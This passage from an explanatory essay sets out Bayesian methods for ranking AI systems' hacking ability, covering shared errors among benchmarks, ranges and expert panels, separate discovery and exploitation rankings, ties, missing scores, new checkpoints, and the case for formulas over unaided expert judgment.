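The largest change comes from an error that all three sources share. Suppose none of them involves active defenders, and A makes much more noise than B during an attack. Every source would then overstate A's lead on a defended network. If defenders would hurt both systems equally, the error would cancel out. The analyst doesn't know which system the shared error favors, so its average is zero. Its standard deviation in this example is 0.5. The total standard error is therefore √(0.38² + 0.5²), or 0.63, and the probability that A is ahead falls to 84%.

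Even with unlimited benchmark tasks, range runs and experts of the same kind, the standard error would never fall below 0.5, so a lead of 0.63 could never give A more than about an 89% chance of being ahead. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

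The analyst has to judge the size of the shared error, because three sources with the same blind spot can agree perfectly and still be wrong. A standard deviation of 0.25 for that error would give A a 91% chance of being ahead, and a standard deviation of 1 would give 72%. The analyst should publish several such figures. The prior matters less. If the analyst had started by thinking that A and B were probably similar, with a standard deviation of 1 for the gap between them, the 84% would fall to 80%.

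### What does each source add?

Dropping one source at a time shows how much the ranking depends on it. With the shared error included, the example gives:

| Evidence used | Probability that A is ahead |
|---|---|
| All three sources | 84% |
| Without benchmarks | 75% |
| Without the official range | 87% |
| Without experts | 84% |

A stays ahead every time, so no source decides the order alone. The benchmarks matter most, while the experts add almost nothing.

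The same panel would be much more useful if the experts had judged without seeing the scores and had watched both systems operate against real defenders, so that their errors were independent of the other two sources' errors. Their standard error would still be 0.8, but their weight would rise to 38% and the probability that A is ahead would rise to 90%. Experts add far more when they know about something the tests leave out, even if their estimates are rough, than when they interpret published scores.

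The analyst should also drop groups of sources that might share a bias, such as everything a developer reported about its own models or every test based on V8. The analyst should tell readers if A leads only because of its developer's own figures.

The dropped results can also test the model, which should be able to predict them from the remaining results. If its 90% ranges contain far fewer than 90% of the dropped results, the error terms are too small. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* similarly leaves out one reference model at a time and uses the prediction errors to set the uncertainty for new models.

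### Separate rankings for discovery and exploitation

Describing each system by a single ability value is an approximation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a similar equation to general AI tests, acknowledges that one number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities. The problem is worse for hacking, as Claude Opus 4.6's uneven results on Firefox showed.

The analyst can instead estimate two abilities for each system, discovery and exploitation. ExploitBench would help estimate only exploitation, blind comparisons of flaw reports only discovery, and a range both. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) took a simpler approach to marketing ideas, fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and a separate one to the votes for each of three kinds of task.

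Ghosh and colleagues found evidence that specialised rankings differ from the overall ranking. They ranked language models on 1,000 questions about one topic, such as neuroscience, and compared the result with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.93 for 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Using a small sample causes some disagreement even when the questions are random, so the additional disagreement probably reflects the topic.

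Estimating separate abilities also helps when one skill has few tests, as discovery does. If a lead in one skill usually goes with a lead in the other, exploitation results can help predict discovery. Suppose the gaps between two systems in the two skills have a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 1. A system known to be one unit ahead in exploitation would then have a 72% chance of being ahead in discovery, before any discovery tests. This is a useful starting estimate, but direct results should soon outweigh it.

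If the analyst weights experts differently for each skill, they should also pool the judgments for each skill separately. Dietrich and List point out that a linear pool can give inconsistent probabilities if an expert's weight changes from one event to another.

If one AI system leads in exploitation and another in discovery, which is better overall depends on how much the user cares about each skill. The analyst should either publish two rankings or choose how to weight the two skills before seeing the results.

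### Ties and missing results

Experts will sometimes be unable to choose between two logs, and forcing a choice would only add noise. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each system, as *OSCAR* (2026) does with people's votes on chatbot answers.

Two systems can also be tied in the final ranking because the evidence can't separate them or because the difference is too small to matter. In the worked example, the analyst might ignore any lead smaller than 0.2, which would raise a 50% success rate only to 55%. With the shared error included, there is a 75% chance that A leads by more than 0.2, a 15% chance that the two are within 0.2 of each other and a 9% chance that B leads by more than 0.2 (the total isn't 100% because of rounding). Reporting these three probabilities is more informative than reporting only an 84% chance that A is ahead.

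A numbered list can make small differences look large. In *Creativity Benchmark*, the highest-ranked model would win only about 61% of comparisons with the lowest-ranked one. Grouping systems into tiers helps, but the boundaries can be hard to draw. If the ranking declares a winner only at 90% probability, A might tie with B and B with C, while A is clearly ahead of C. A table showing the probability for each pair avoids forcing systems into tiers.

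In the Bayesian model, a missing result neither helps nor hurts a system directly. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) handles gaps this way, so the estimate of an ability with little evidence stays uncertain. The model can also use results that Epoch AI's index had to leave out, such as Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, which fit into the success-count formula.

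Ghosh and colleagues removed up to 95% of their results and still recovered similar rankings. However, they removed the results at random, while AI developers choose which scores to publish. If developers tend to hide bad scores, treating missing scores as random will make their models look better than they are. The analyst can replace each suspicious missing score with a poor but plausible one and check whether the ranking changes.

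### When a model changes

A new checkpoint should enter the ranking as a new system, but the old checkpoint's results still help estimate its ability. The analyst can set the new checkpoint's prior to the old ability plus an uncertain change. If the old ability has a standard error of 0.3 and changes between checkpoints typically have a standard deviation of 0.8, the new prior has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.8²), or 0.85. A few new runs can then change the estimate substantially.

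The prior should allow for a new version performing worse than the previous one, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on ExploitGym. If only the safeguards change, only the ranking of what the public can use needs new tests.

The scale must also stay fixed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* keeps each task's difficulty constant as new models arrive, so that later abilities are comparable with earlier ones. But a task can become easier when someone publishes its solution. The analyst should then drop it or treat it as a new task for later models. The experts need new seed questions too.

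### Has anyone merged expert judgments and test scores?

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of AI hacking ability that combines security experts' scored judgments with test results in one model, though several projects have done part of this.

Ghosh and colleagues come closest to merging all the evidence into one ranking, though not in security. They combined results from two large sets of language-model tests with votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. Each test question or vote ranks some of the language models, and the method estimates the abilities that make all those rankings most likely.

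The voters were ordinary users, not experts, and nobody scored them on seed questions. Turning every result into a ranking also discards the size of each lead. Ghosh and colleagues defend this by pointing to evidence that rankings carry over to new tests better than scores do. Their method can also rank A above B in two separate sets of data but below B when the sets are combined, though they found that this wasn't a problem in practice.

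In security, Epoch AI's index covers only test scores, and its review discusses practitioners' reports separately. Murray and colleagues combined experts' estimates with benchmark results to estimate damage, not to rank systems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* calibrates judges against test results, but the judges are language models, and the aim is to predict the test results rather than add to them.

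All the parts of a joint model therefore exist, but no one has tested the full model on AI hacking. A first attempt should report a ranking from the test scores alone alongside the merged one, and check which better predicts the next round of results.

### Does a formula hide judgment?

One could object that the formula makes guesses look scientific. Somebody chose the sources, the correlation of 0.5 and the size of the shared error, so perhaps an experienced specialist should just read all the evidence and decide the ranking.

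Psychologists have compared these two approaches for decades. Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as reoffending or success in training. The formulas did at least as well as the professionals in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) analysed 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and clearly worse in 6–16%.

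The advantage can be larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) found that predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with actual performance when a formula combined the information, and at 0.28 when people did.

The formula doesn't need the best weights. Robyn Dawes showed this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one example, people's predictions of graduate students' grades had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while adding up the same information with equal weights gave 0.60. People are often good at knowing which facts matter but inconsistent in how they combine them. The exact weights also matter little in the worked example, where weighting the three sources equally would change A's estimated lead only from 0.63 to 0.60.

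These studies support using a formula to combine evidence, but they don't support removing experts as a source of that evidence. A specialist may notice that a model nearly completed a cyber range before a server failed, which no score would show. That observation can go into the formula like any other evidence.

The research also has limits here, because its formulas mostly predicted outcomes that researchers could check, often in settings with many similar past cases. An AI ranking covers a few dozen systems, the newest of which may work differently from the rest, and nobody observes ability directly. Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. It predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. A configuration mistake in a cyber range is a similar reason to overrule a formula.

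People who are free to overrule a formula tend to make too many exceptions. To limit this, the analyst can require a specific, written reason for each exception, based on something the data don't already reflect, and keep both the original and adjusted rankings. Comparing both rankings with later results will then show whether the exceptions helped.

The objection is correct that the formula still depends on judgment. In the worked example, the assumption about shared error changed A's probability more than the choice between independent and correlated experts did. But that assumption is written as a number, so anyone who disagrees can replace it and recalculate the ranking. A specialist who reads all the evidence and names a winner also makes an assumption about active defenders, possibly without noticing. The formula obscures judgment mainly when the analyst tries many settings and publishes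 only one, so the analyst should choose the settings in advance and release the data and code.
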